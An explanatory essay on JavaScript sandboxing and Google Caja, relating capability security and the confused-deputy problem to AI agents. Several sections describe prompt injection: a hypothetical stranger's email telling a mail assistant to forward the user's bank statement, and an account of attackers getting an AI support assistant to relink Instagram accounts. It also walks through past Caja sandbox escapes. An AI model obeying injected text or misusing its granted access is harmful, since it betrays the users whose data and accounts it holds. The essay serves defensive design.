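# What JavaScript sandboxing teaches about separating trusted and untrusted text in AI agents

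## Web pages, agents and the mixing of trusted and untrusted content

JavaScript sandboxing means running one party's JavaScript inside another party's web page or program while limiting what that code can do. JavaScript is the programming language of web pages, and a single page often contains code from several authors who have no reason to trust one another. Google's Caja, a project of the late 2000s, addressed this by rewriting untrusted JavaScript so that it could use only the powers the page gave it.

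AI agents have brought back a problem similar to the one web engineers faced when untrusted code ran alongside valuable data. An agent is a language model with tools, which are software functions that let it search files, send mail, spend money or delete records. To be of much use, it has to read text from outside, and some of that text comes from people who want to misuse the tools.

### A stranger's gadget and a stranger's email

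In 2007, Google offered a personal start page that signed-in users could fill with gadgets, small programs for things like weather or stock prices, many of them written by outside authors. The author of a malicious gadget controls all of its code, and the browser runs that code as written. What the code can reach depends on how the page includes it. If the page loads it as one of its own scripts, the gadget can read everything on the page, use the cookies that identify the signed-in user, and send requests to the site's servers as that user. *MashupOS*, by Howell, Jackson and colleagues, describes Google's warning to users that such a gadget could give its author their Google cookies and settings for other gadgets, and that they should click OK only if they trusted the author.

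Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox and send mail on the user's behalf, and the user asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the assistant to find the latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address. The stranger controls only the wording of that email; he has no password and cannot run code in the mailbox. He gains nothing if the assistant just summarises his sentence, but if the model treats it as an instruction, he gains the assistant's access to every message in the mailbox and its ability to send mail under the user's name.

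The gadget's code will run when the page loads it, but the agent may not follow the instructions in the email. In both cases, the size of the loss depends on what the gadget or the agent is able to do.

### How browsers keep sites apart

A browser's main defence is the same-origin rule. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of scheme (such as HTTP or HTTPS), host name and port number. Code from one origin can freely use the objects of pages from the same origin but, with few exceptions, not those of pages from other origins. The definition includes the scheme because otherwise an attacker on the network could corrupt a site's unencrypted page and use it to attack the encrypted one. The rule is crude in places. Barth gives the example of a university that puts every student's home page on one host, so all the students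 share an origin and have no protection from each other.

A web page may generally send a request to another origin but may not read the response. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that a ban on sending would also ban links from one site to another, without which there would be no web.

Scripts are the large exception. A page may load a script from any origin, and the browser runs it with the powers of the page that loaded it. Howell and colleagues give the example of a housing site that loads Google's map code. The map code can read the housing site's page and cookies but has no access to Google's own pages.

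The cautious alternative is the iframe, a page nested in a rectangle of another page. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a university course text, explains that an iframe keeps the origin of its own address. A gadget in an iframe from a separate origin can draw and compute inside its rectangle but cannot read the start page around it.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) occurs when a site accidentally includes a stranger's script in its own page. For example, a forum might copy a visitor's comment that contains a script into its HTML. Every later reader's browser then runs that script with the forum's full authority. Email posed the same danger long before AI assistants read it. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Caja* that if a webmail site let messages carry scripts, opening one could delete the inbox. Most sites therefore stripped all scripts from outside content, which was safe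 but also removed everything interactive.

### Why iframes were not enough in 2007

Around 2007 many developers wanted the interactive parts back. One of Caja's engineers recalls in *Google Caja* that gadgets and "mashups" were "all the rage". A mashup is a page that combines material from several sites, such as housing advertisements on a Google map. The pieces have to interact, so that clicking on the map brings up the advertisement and the advertisement can recentre the map.

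At the time, a page could not call a function inside an iframe from another origin, and the iframe did not resize to fit its contents, so users had to scroll inside it. Some developers worked around these restrictions by fetching everything through their own server, which added delay and made that server a bottleneck. Others had the partner site deliver its data as a script, which gave the partner full control of the page. AOL wanted other sites to be able to add contacts to its chat widget, and according to Howell and colleagues, it chose the open arrangement and relied on a dialog box with an OK button for security. In *Protection and communication abstractions for web browsers in MashupOS*, Wang and Howell describe browsers as offering a choice between no trust and full trust.

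One solution was to keep the two sides isolated but let them exchange messages containing only data. MashupOS proposed this, and browsers eventually added postMessage, a function that lets pages of different origins exchange messages. The other solution was to let untrusted code into the page and control which objects it could access, but browsers had no mechanism for this. Barth warns that withholding a privilege from one part of an origin is futile, because that part can usually obtain it from the other parts. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the current HTML standard, still assumes that two actors sharing an origin trust each other and have the same authority. Anyone who wanted to separate code within an origin had to do it in the programming language.

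### References as permissions

The theory for doing so already existed. In the object-capability model, code can affect only the objects it has references to. A reference lets a program use an object, such as a file, a button on the page or a network connection. A reference that programs cannot forge both names the object and gives the right to use it, and is called a capability. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a security company, lists the only three ways a program can get a capability: creating the object itself, receiving the capability from another program that holds it, or starting out with it because the program's creator supplied it (endowment).

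*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) explains how one object can pass a reference to another, using three objects named Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice holds references to Bob and Carol. She calls `bob.foo(carol)`, which gives Bob her reference to Carol, and Bob can then use Carol. If Alice lacked either reference, she could not introduce them. Two groups of objects with no references between them therefore stay separate permanently, because no object can connect them. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

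This property makes security review easier. A reviewer can draw the objects as dots and the references as arrows, and untrusted code cannot reach an object unless a path of arrows leads from the code to it, whatever the code does. The argument covers only access through references, though. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* sets aside covert channels, such as one program signalling to another by keeping the processor busy.

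Ordinary JavaScript almost fits the model. An object needs a reference to another object to use it, but all scripts in a page also share a global environment, which gives them access to nearly everything.

### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler, which turned users' source code into runnable programs, in a system directory called SYSX. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in SYSX too. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had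 permission. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each one inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write any file in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Tymshare added a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

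A confused deputy is a program, like the compiler, that one party tricks into misusing authority it received from another. The compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, but no way to specify which authority to use for each write.

The trick works because of ambient authority, which is power a program has because of who runs it, not because someone granted it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone authorized to use it. If an authorized person is tricked into approaching the wrong door, it still opens. Barth applies the term to the browser, where a script gets its authority from the origin of the page that contains it, so an attacker who injects a script into a page gains the authority of that page's origin.

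Two Unix commands that make the same copy show the alternative. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names, and it needs access to all of the user's files because it could be given any name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. Miller and Shapiro observe that `cat` therefore needs no authority beyond those two files, although Unix gives it the rest of the user's authority anyway. Limiting `cat` to the two files would follow the principle of least authority, which gives a component only the powers its present task needs.

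Capabilities would have protected the billing file in the same way. The operators would give the compiler a capability only for the statistics file, and the user would pass in a capability for an output file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it, even if they knew its name.

Handing over a plain capability can still give too much access, because the access is full and permanent. Programmers limit it by handing over an intermediate object instead. Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one. For example, a program with full access to a disk can create a wrapper that only reads one folder, and hand over the wrapper. For revocation, Alice gives Bob a forwarder that passes his calls on to Carol, and keeps a switch for herself. When she turns the switch off, the forwarder stops working for Bob and for anyone he has passed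 it to. This technique dates from 1974. Miller acknowledges that if Carol answers a call by returning a direct reference to herself, Bob can bypass the forwarder. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses in either direction.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an AI model reads as data makes it follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* says that agents "cannot reliably separate instructions from data".

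Prompt injection closely resembles XSS, since in both attacks content turns into commands. But HTML has a formal grammar, so a sanitizer can find a script in a user's comment and delete it without changing the words around it. An instruction in English looks like any other sentence, and a filter that removed every email containing a request would remove most of the mail. Developers can mark outside text with delimiters and train models to disregard instructions inside it, but neither method gives the guarantee that removing a script does.

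Agents accumulate ambient authority. Semgrep describes a client that connects to a file server, a database, a mail account and a command shell. The client can use all four, so an instruction hidden in an email can trigger a shell command. The essay proposes granting capabilities for each task instead. An agent summarising first-quarter reports would get read access to that one folder for five minutes, so it couldn't obey a line in a report telling it to delete all files.

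That deals with deletion, but it does less for the email assistant, whose job may require both reading and sending mail. Hardy's compiler becomes safe because the user's choice of file arrives with the user's own right to write there. A stranger's email grants no rights, but its text can influence which of its existing capabilities the assistant uses, so the assistant can misuse capabilities it legitimately holds. Semgrep's promise of "no confused deputies" under capabilities is therefore too strong for agents.

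Attackers do not always need to hide their instructions, either. Stack Overflow's article recounts how, in 2026, attackers took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link their own email address to someone else's account and then send a password reset there. The assistant was a confused deputy, but the attack involved no injection through outside data. The attackers were the assistant's users and made their requests openly, so even a model that perfectly resisted hidden instructions could have made the same mistake. A separate part of the system should have verified that the address belonged to the account, but that check never ran.

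### Orders, reach and the flow of information

Three questions help in judging any defence, and a good answer to one may leave the others wide open.

1. Can untrusted content give orders?
2. What can the component reach if it obeys?
3. Where can information go?

Stripping scripts from webmail leaves a message little power to control the browser. An iframe lets untrusted code run but limits what it can reach. Neither does much to protect information once an attacker's code has read it. Because the same-origin rule lets pages send data to other sites, an injected script that has read a secret can usually send it to the attacker. According to Barth, some browsers tried to prevent this, including by taint tracking, which follows sensitive data as a program copies it, but those designs proved difficult to implement at the time.

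Capabilities mainly limit what code can reach, but they can also limit the flow of information, since code without a reference to the network has no official way to use it. Miller and Shapiro compare such code to a pocket calculator from a maker the buyer does not trust. Its sums may be wrong, but it has no outside connection through which to send anyone the buyer's finances. The comparison fails for a component that needs both secret data and a way to send data out. If the email assistant can delete messages but not send them, the bank statement stays private, but the stranger's message can still cause the assistant to empty the inbox. If the assistant can only read the mailbox and reply to the sender of the message it is reading, its reach is very small, but that sender is the stranger, and the reply can contain the bank statement.

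## Google Caja: rewriting JavaScript so that it holds only the powers it is given

Ben Laurie, who led Google's Caja team, announced the project in November 2007. He had earlier written CaPerl, which compiled a slightly modified Perl into ordinary Perl that enforced capability rules. For Caja, he proposed that programmers write in a large subset of unmodified JavaScript, which a compiler would turn into standard JavaScript with the security rules built in. Their programs would also run without the compiler, "though it won't be secure, of course!", as Financial Cryptography (2007) quoted him.

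Mark Miller had already designed a capability language, E, when he joined the project. Mike Samuel had a complete JavaScript parser and a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar. Ihab Awad added a system that matched patterns in a parsed program and replaced them with other code. The three wrote the first specification with Mike Stay and Laurie. Jasvir Nagra and Kevin Reid later joined the core team, according to *Google Caja*.

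In the June 2008 specification, Miller and colleagues promised that sites could accept scripts in outside content without requiring users to change browsers. They also promised that a program written in Caja's subset of JavaScript would behave the same with or without Caja, apart from a few listed exceptions. A program that broke the subset's rules would normally fail rather than keep running and behave differently, so developers could write and debug gadgets in an ordinary browser.

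### Why JavaScript was hard to confine

The JavaScript of 2007 broke the object-capability model by giving references away in several places where no programmer had asked it to.

The obvious way for a script to get powers it had not been given was through the shared global environment, where it could reach the whole page under the name `document`. Removing the global names was not enough, because JavaScript objects inherit behaviour from shared objects called prototypes. Even an empty list, written `[]`, leads to `Array.prototype`, which every list in the page shares. A guest script that replaced a method there would change how the host's own lists worked, and two supposedly isolated guests could use the shared object to pass messages to each other.

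The keyword `this` was a worse problem. It stands for the object a function is working on, but that object depends on how the function is called. A function called outside any object received the global object as `this`, so a guest could get the entire page by calling a one-line function that returned `this`. Miller and colleagues also describe how a client could steal a secret that an object keeps in a property called `x_`. If the object stores any value the client gives it in another property, the client can give it a function that returns `this.x_`, then get the secret by calling that function through the object.

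Finally, `eval` runs any string as code, and a compiler that checks a program in advance cannot check a string the program assembles later. Hiding the name `eval` is not enough, because every function has a `constructor` property that leads to `Function`, which also turns strings into code.

Browser makers kept adding properties to built-in objects, which the language standard allowed. Some had put `eval` on `Object.prototype`, from which nearly every other object inherits. A list of forbidden features would have gone out of date with the next browser release, so Caja's designers listed the permitted ones instead.

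### How the cajoler worked

A site that accepted gadgets ran each one's HTML, CSS and JavaScript through a compiler called the cajoler. The cajoler parsed the code and first rejected anything it could recognise as dangerous without running it. This included the `with` statement, which makes it unclear what a variable name refers to, any use of `this` outside a few fixed positions, and names ending in two underscores, because Firefox used such names for its internals.

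The cajoler could not check every property access by reading the code, because in an expression like `foo[bar]` the property name is whatever `bar` contains when the expression runs. It therefore replaced property reads, writes and method calls with calls to a small runtime library, which checked each one as it ran. For a read, the library rejected names ending in an underscore, which Caja reserved for private data. It then looked for a hidden flag marking the property as readable. Without the flag, it allowed the read only if the object was a plain record or list and the property belonged to the object itself. In every other case the guest got `undefined`, JavaScript's value for something that does not exist.

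The library froze shared prototypes, so an attempt to change one raised an error. It also attached each method to its object to control what `this` could refer to. When guest code read a method from an object, it received a wrapper that would run only on that object.

The cajoler then wrapped the whole program in a function. It turned each free variable, meaning a name that the gadget used without defining it, into a property of an object named `IMPORTS___`. The finished function had no free variables, so it could not name anything in the surrounding page. The host site supplied the imports object when it called the function, so the gadget started with only a standard set of harmless built-ins and whatever the host had put in that object. `eval` needed no special treatment at this stage because the host left it out.

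Caja converted the gadget's HTML in a similar way. In *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja*, West, a web developer who had recently left Yahoo!, shows a search form with one text box and one button turning into a chain of JavaScript calls that build the form. This gave Caja control over everything the gadget wrote to the page, but West disliked it because the form disappeared for anyone browsing without JavaScript.

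Rewriting the code would not have protected the page if the host had put the real `document` into the imports object. Each element of a page links to its parent, so code that holds a single button can follow those links to the top of the page. The host therefore passed in "tamed" objects, wrappers that looked like parts of a page but offered only the operations the host had approved. These operations returned more wrappers instead of real elements. Capability researchers call this arrangement a membrane. The project's description on Open Hub uses the name "virtual iframes". The gadget seems to have a whole page to itself but can change only a bounded part of the containing page.

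Miller and colleagues compare the arrangement to an operating system, with the guest as an ordinary program and the tamed objects as system calls. The risk moved to the host's side of the boundary, which was written by hand in plain JavaScript and "needs to maintain delicate invariants that it is easy to get wrong". If a site's wrapper accidentally returned a real page element, even a perfect compiler would not have helped. Miller and colleagues advised sites to keep the handwritten part very small and to write most services in Caja itself.

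### A small gadget, before and after

In March 2010 the developer blog of Google's social network orkut (2010) demonstrated Caja with a gadget that shows the user's text in bold. Slightly simplified, its script is:

```
function inBold() {
  var text = document.getElementById("plainText").value;
  var out = document.getElementById("boldText");
  out.innerHTML = "<b>" + text + "</b>";
}
```

Under the rewriting rules of the 2008 specification, and with the steps written out separately, the body becomes roughly:

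```
var doc  = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, 'document');
var box  = ___.callPub(doc, 'getElementById', ['plainText']);
var text = ___.readPub(box, 'value');
var out  = ___.callPub(doc, 'getElementById', ['boldText']);
___.setPub(out, 'innerHTML', '<b>' + text + '</b>');
```

The three underscores are the name of the runtime library. `document` is now an entry in the imports object, where the host has put a tamed document. The call to `getElementById` searches only the gadget's own part of the page, so it can find the gadget's text box but not the host's password field.

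The gadget mistakenly inserts the user's text into the page as HTML. Without Caja, if an attacker persuades someone to paste in text containing a script, the browser may run it. With Caja, the last line passes the text to a tamed element, which cleans the HTML before any of it reaches the real page. The orkut team argued that Caja protects users from careless gadget authors as well as malicious ones.

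A malicious author might add a few lines to the gadget. If they read `document.cookie`, they get whatever the host chose to supply under that name, never the site's real cookies. If they climb from the text box through its parent elements, they can go no further than the edge of the gadget's area. `XMLHttpRequest`, the browser's tool for contacting servers, is a free variable, so it is `undefined` unless the host has provided a version of it. In later releases, the host could also supply a function that decided which web addresses a gadget might load. A user's jQuery example failed in 2012 because the user's own page was forbidding all outside addresses, as a Caja developer signing as jas (2012) pointed out.

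Caja let every guest, including the gadget, use the clock and the random-number generator without being given them. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the clock makes it easier to leak information through timing, and that a badly made random-number generator could reveal how often other code had used it. Caja also did not limit processor time. In *Does Caja protect against browser DoS?*, Quick Bear (2011) ran a cajoled page that opened a new alert every 50 milliseconds and had to close the tab.

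Hosts could also connect gadgets to each other, which was hard with the iframes of the time. Two gadgets could communicate only through a changeable object that the host had put into both their imports. The host could make this connection very narrow. In the specification's example, a counter has one function for counting up and another for counting down. A guest that receives only the first can raise the count and see the result, but can do nothing else to the counter. Similarly, the host of a housing site could give advertisements a function that recentres the map without giving them the map itself.

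A gadget in an iframe also has more power than its separate origin suggests. *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties* (Nagra and Samuel, 2010) lists what any page could do at the time, whatever its origin: redirect other frames, start downloads, scan the local network, find out which sites the user had visited, and send requests to any site with the user's cookies attached. Browser makers could remove these powers, but a social network could not wait for that. Nagra and Samuel argued that networks would compete for developers by granting generous powers, without being able to police the developers or foresee every attack. With Caja, a network could grant a power and later restrict it by changing its own wrapper, without breaking existing gadgets.

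### Cajita, Valija and existing libraries

The 2008 specification defined two languages, Cajita and full Caja. Cajita ("little box") had no `this`. The specification described it as small enough for people to understand its security properties and recommended it for new code. Full Caja allowed `this` under restrictions so that developers could bring over existing programs. The rules for doing so took up a good part of the document, which itself mentioned "Rube-Goldbergian complexity".

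Even full Caja was too strict for the popular libraries. Many of them relied on "monkey patching", or changing the language's built-in objects while a program runs, for example by adding a new method to every list. Caja froze these objects. In July 2008 Tobie Langel, from the team behind the Prototype library, visited the Caja team to explain what Prototype needed. Miller (2008) reports in *Monkey patching safely with Valija* that the Caja team had hoped to support Prototype with a set of special exceptions, and that the visit changed their view of the problem.

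To support ordinary JavaScript, the Caja team built Valija, which simulated it on top of Cajita. The cajoler translated a Valija program into Cajita, and Cajita's rules then applied to the result. A mistake in the translation might break a gadget, but it could not give the gadget more power. This was a good design because the large, messy code for compatibility no longer had to be correct for the system to be safe. Valija later became the default, and programmers had to ask for Cajita explicitly.

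*Google Caja* still conflicted with some existing code because it stored its bookkeeping in hidden properties on ordinary objects. JavaScript's `for/in` loop lists all the properties of an object, so existing loops also picked up Caja's entries. Careful programmers already put a guard inside such loops, but *Innocent code vs Caja*, the team's post to jQuery's developers, acknowledges that plenty of code inside and outside Google had none. The team wrote a separate tool to insert the guards. Library developers also worked on compatibility, but O'Reilly's *Use Precajoled JavaScript Libraries* describes only subsets of YUI (Yahoo!'s own library), jQuery and Prototype as far enough along to use.

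### Yahoo!, MySpace and Google's own products

MySpace was the first large site to adopt Caja. It opened its developer platform in February 2008 and planned to show the resulting widgets to the public in March. Its staff would review every widget before the launch. *MySpace Unveils Developer Platform* reports that they did not expect to continue these reviews afterwards and would rely on Caja, which a MySpace vice president called a "JavaScript sanitizer".

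Developers complained on the first day. MySpace had signed up to OpenSocial, a common interface meant to let one gadget run on many social networks. Epshteyn (2008), in *MySpace Platform Insults OpenSocial*, objected that MySpace would not let gadgets load script files from their developers' servers. A few days later he added that MySpace was forcing code through Caja "even though it's already in an iframe", and that this made MySpace incompatible with the other OpenSocial sites.

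Yahoo!'s application platform was using Caja by October 2008, which surprised Willison, who had not realised that Caja was ready for production (*Yahoo, Caja, OpenSocial*). On 15 December Yahoo! opened My Yahoo! and Yahoo! Mail to outside gadgets, and the next day Willison (2008) quoted Laurie's delighted estimate that Caja had gained 275 million users. That figure was the audience of the two sites, and *Yahoo!/Google Caja Javascript Sandbox* (Metablocks, 2009) noted that people would have to find the applications before they could use them.

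Metablocks' developers needed several workarounds when building applications for the platform, including one for reading XML data from a server. They reported that some developers preferred Facebook's rival system, which offered less but worked as promised, to Caja, where everything was supposed to work but not everything did.

In October 2009 Caja gadgets reached the Yahoo! home page. Heilmann showed developers in Paris one that added translation links to a Twitter feed (*Introduction to Yahoo Open Applications*, 2009). In a message that Rees forwarded to a W3C list (*Caja gadgets on Yahoo! home page!!*, 2009), Miller noted that Facebook also isolated its applications by rewriting JavaScript. He concluded that rewriting had overtaken iframes as the main way to isolate code within a page on the very largest sites.

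He mentioned in passing that Yahoo! had kept iframes underneath Caja as a backstop, and Epshteyn's complaint shows that MySpace had too. The two biggest deployments therefore ran Caja inside iframes, which it was meant to make unnecessary, so neither shows how well Caja alone would have protected users. Keeping the iframes was sensible engineering, but developers had to work within both sets of restrictions.

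Google was more hesitant to require Caja on its own social network, orkut, where gadget developers could choose to switch it on with one line in the gadget's settings. To encourage them, orkut ranked gadgets that used Caja higher in its directory and planned to give them a badge. The orkut team also planned to require Caja for chat gadgets, which two friends could open together in a chat window, but in April 2010 it stopped work on the interface these gadgets used.

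Caja also confined user-supplied scripts on Google Sites and in Google Apps Script, Google's tool for writing small programs around its office products. Its most ambitious use, in the collaboration tool Google Wave, never shipped. The team demonstrated live programs inside a shared document that could in turn contain more Wave documents with programs in them, but Google cancelled Wave two days later.

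### Speed, and help from the language

Developers worried about speed from the start. In *facebook vs myspaceopensocial development*, Thoughtlabs warned that Caja might slow scripts down and asked what would happen to a MySpace profile with twenty applications. Nagra and Samuel name three sources of overhead: the rewritten code was longer, it made checks as it ran, and every operation on the page went through a wrapper.

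Cajita had no `this`, so objects could not share methods, and each new object needed its own copy of every one. This alarmed the developers of Lively Kernel, whose programs constantly created simple points with dozens of methods each. Awad (2008), in *Cajita optimization strategy proposal*, suggested that the cajoler avoid the copying by keeping a program's variables in numbered lists. To support the choice of lists, he reported that adding an entry to one took 382 microseconds, against 1,061 for an ordinary object. Another participant reran the test in other browsers. In a development version of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, adding to a list took 77.5 microseconds, against 1,125 for an object. In Internet Explorer 7, which he considered the most important browser, the difference was hardly worth the trouble, at 1,640 against 1,875. A third participant doubted that the scheme would save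 any time or memory. Awad still wanted to keep the overhead as low as possible, because "2X is not insignificant" for a project that had to win over developers.

Tricks like this depended on engines that Caja's developers did not control. A change to the language would help in every browser, and Miller sat on the committee that maintained the JavaScript standard, ECMAScript. *Google Caja* credits `Object.freeze`, part of the standard's fifth edition, directly to his advocacy. The 2008 version of Caja had its own `caja.freeze`, which set a hidden flag on an object. Only rewritten code checked the flag, so Caja had to turn every write in a guest program into a function call that included the check. With `Object.freeze`, the browser's engine blocks changes to the object from any code, so the rewriting is unnecessary.

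The fifth edition's strict mode, which programmers turn on with a single line, removed other reasons for rewriting. It bans `with`, stops passing the global object as `this` to functions called on their own, and lets a compiler tell from a program's text which variable each name refers to. Connolly (2009) told a W3C mailing list that the new work borrowed from Caja and other projects to secure JavaScript.

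In a 2010 talk, *From E to EcmaScript and back again*, Miller called the third edition of ECMAScript one of the hardest object-oriented languages to secure and the fifth edition one of the easiest. The new approach, Secure ECMAScript (SES), needed only a script of about three kilobytes at the top of the page. Before any guest code ran, the script repaired non-standard browser behaviour, deleted every built-in object not on an approved list, replaced `eval` and `Function` with safe versions, and froze what remained. The guest code then needed checking, but hardly any rewriting. Caja kept the tamed page objects, because no change to the language could determine which parts of a page a gadget should have access to.

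Old browsers did not support strict mode, so Caja had to keep a second version that imitated it by rewriting code. In November 2012 the strict-mode version was still labelled "experimental" because older gadgets behaved slightly differently under the two versions. The following spring, David (2013) asked in *A lighter, more easily deployable version of Caja* for something smaller and easier to install. Nagra could recommend the strict-mode version, which cleaned HTML and CSS in the browser without a server.

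Caja's engineers disagreed about how fast it was. When Power (2020), in *Caja performance recommendations*, asked about putting about twenty outside components on one page, Reid replied that SES's preparations slowed JavaScript down significantly, that cleaning HTML and CSS added a lot more work, and that the old rewriting mode was slower still. Miller answered a few hours later that the overhead of SES was negligible, but neither engineer gave a measurement.

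## How Caja was broken, and why Google archived it in 2021

In early 2016 Michał Bentkowski, who tested web applications for the Polish security company Securitum, looked for bugs in Google Docs because Google pays outsiders who report them. Users could extend a document with Google Apps Script and show their own HTML in a sidebar. In a mode called NATIVE, Caja kept that HTML away from the rest of the page, so a script that escaped from Caja would run with the authority of docs.google.com. Bentkowski writes in an article for Securitum that he escaped twice there and once on another Google site. He dates the start of the work only to "the beginning of this year", but the Polish original appeared in a 2016 magazine issue, *Bezpieczeństwo aplikacji WWW* by Bentkowski, Janicki and colleagues (2016), and Vumetric's news index (2016) dates SecurityWeek's report, *Google Patches Vulnerabilities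 in Caja Tool*, to 5 July 2016.

### One name, several spellings

NATIVE used the version of Caja that was built on JavaScript's strict mode and hardly rewrote guest code. Before running a program, Caja scanned its text for every word that could be a variable name. For each one, it either hid the browser's object of that name or replaced it with a tamed substitute. A guest that wrote `window` got a tamed window, but any name the scan missed still led to the real object.

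Caja's developers had anticipated that a guest might assemble the word `window` from two halves while the program ran, so Caja also scanned every string that a guest tried to turn into code or HTML. But JavaScript lets programmers write a character in a name by its Unicode number. The letter w has the number 77 in hexadecimal, so `\u0077indow` and `window` are the same name. Caja's scan did not decode the escaped spelling, but the browser did, which gave Bentkowski the real `window`.

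The Caja team had already come across this ambiguity. About five years earlier, Samuel, one of Caja's designers, had tested how JavaScript engines treated the keyword `this` with one letter escaped, in *this vs thi\u0073*. He found that many seemed to "diverge wildly from the spec and from each other", and he kept the test file in Caja's repository.

Google corrected the scan about two weeks after Bentkowski's report. By then, the sixth edition of ECMAScript had introduced another spelling, `\u{77}`, which the corrected scan did not decode either. Attackers could not use it at first, because Caja also ran guest code through the parser acorn, which supported only the fifth edition and rejected the new spelling as a syntax error. Bentkowski needed a way to make acorn skip a line that the browser would still run.

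Bentkowski found a bypass in how acorn handled comments. For compatibility with old pages, browsers treat `<!--` in a script as the start of a comment that runs to the end of the line. Acorn did too, but after skipping those four characters it called a routine written for ordinary `//` comments, which skipped two more before looking for the end of the line. If the line ended immediately after `<!--`, acorn skipped the line break and treated the whole next line as a comment, while the browser ran it. Google took another two weeks to issue a more general patch. According to SecurityWeek, it paid him $5,000 for the flaws in Docs.

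Both escapes worked because the checker and the browser interpreted the same text differently, so Caja approved one program and the browser ran another. Decoding one more spelling fixes one case, but the next difference in interpretation can allow another escape. A filter that screens prompts before a language model reads them has a similar weakness. The original cajoler was less exposed because it parsed the guest's program and wrote out a new one, so a line it mistook for a comment would have been missing from the output. The strict-mode version dropped most of that rewriting and lost some of the protection it gave.

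### New syntax and renamed elements

Caja's maintainers brought the rewriting back the following year. Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, reported "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox". Browsers had recently added an `import` expression and asynchronous functions, both of which offered new ways to run a string as code. SES, the strict-mode layer underneath Caja, did not account for them and could not block them.

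SES's approved list covered only built-in objects, but these features were new syntax, which a guest could use without looking up any global object. From then on, Caja parsed and rewrote all guest code so that only constructs it recognized could reach the browser. As a result, error messages no longer pointed to the right place in the programmer's source.

The June 2019 flaw came from how Caja handled elements it did not permit in a guest's HTML. Caja renamed them, for example from `<title>` to `<caja-v-title>`, so that they could stay in the page without their usual effects. But an element's name also determines how a browser reads its contents. Inside `<title>`, `<b>` is plain text, so Caja left it unfiltered. Once the element was renamed, the browser read `<b>` as a tag. An attacker could use this to get a more dangerous tag past Caja's filter.

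Reid (2019) described this in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* as a complete breach of the part of Caja that confined page content. Sites that did not let guests draw on a page were safe. Sites that used only Caja's HTML sanitizer, without its JavaScript sandbox, were potentially at risk if they had renaming switched on. The breach occurred because Caja interpreted the original correctly but then changed it, so the interpretation no longer matched the result.

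In April 2018, Reid announced a narrower advisory on the project's forum, *Google Caja Discuss*. It concerned an optional feature of the mode for old browsers, which the project had already deprecated.

Other failures did not involve parsing. In a 2013 advisory, Caja's developers reported that a flaw in the freezing process had left some of the browser's basic objects unfrozen. In 2015 a Mozilla developer found that Firefox could make locked objects extensible again. Mozilla's *Caja Compiler JavaScript sandbox bypass* (2015) rated this flaw moderate. Firefox users were not directly at risk, but sites relying on Caja were, and Caja's developers could not fix the browser's engine themselves.

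*Caja security advisory 2016-05-31* (Reid, 2016) reported a flaw in one of the handwritten wrappers, which Caja's designers had warned in 2008 were easy to get wrong. The wrapper around `google.load`, a function for loading Google's libraries, did not check its arguments carefully enough. A guest could use it to call the host page's functions, though without passing them any arguments, so the damage depended on which functions the page had.

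These failures leave the object-capability argument intact, because it applies only when code can reach objects solely through the references it holds. Caja relied on a parser, a freezing routine, a set of handwritten wrappers and a browser it didn't control to meet that condition, and a mistake in any of them could be enough to let guest code escape the sandbox.

### Copies that missed the patch

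Bentkowski earned his third reward because a patch had not reached every copy of Caja. About two months after Google's second fix, he looked at a demonstration page on developers.google.com, where visitors could enter the address of a script and watch it run inside Caja. The page still loaded an old version that had the first hole.

Visitors were unlikely to enter the malicious code themselves. But Google had not stopped other sites from showing the demo page in an iframe, so an attacker could lay the page invisibly over a fake prize game and persuade a visitor to drag an object across the screen. In Firefox, the drag dropped the attacker's text into the demo's input field. Google paid $3,133.70 for the report of this bug.

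In March 2018, Enguerran Gillier, a security engineer, reported an XSS flaw in Caja. In May, after the fix, he noticed that Google Sites was still using an unpatched copy. According to his account, which Nytro (2018) reposted as *Into the Borg*, the flaw turned out not to be exploitable there.

Gillier then examined the server that fetched scripts for Caja on Google Sites. It accepted only addresses on Google's own domains, but he got around this by hosting a file on Google's cloud service. SecurityWeek reports that his test produced a one-megabyte reply containing private information from Google's internal network. Further requests returned status pages from the machines that run Google's services, with details of their hardware and jobs. Google patched the server within 48 hours and paid Gillier $13,337.

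The server was a confused deputy, because a stranger chose the address and the server fetched it using its own position inside Google's network. The fetch itself did the damage, so Caja's treatment of the script made no difference.

### Apps Script moves to iframes

Google had decided to remove Caja from Apps Script before Bentkowski began. Google (2014) introduced an alternative, IFRAME mode, in December 2014. In October 2015 Gupta (2015), the product's manager, announced in *Google Apps Script* that both Caja modes, NATIVE and the older EMULATED, would end. He explained that iframes made interfaces faster, gave developers a choice of JavaScript libraries and had more capabilities. He did not mention any flaw in Caja.

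New scripts used iframes by default from November 2015, and EMULATED stopped working in December. Gupta had scheduled the end of NATIVE for 30 June 2016, but Google's published schedule of retired features lists it as 6 July, the day after SecurityWeek's story. The decision to end NATIVE predated that story by almost nine months.

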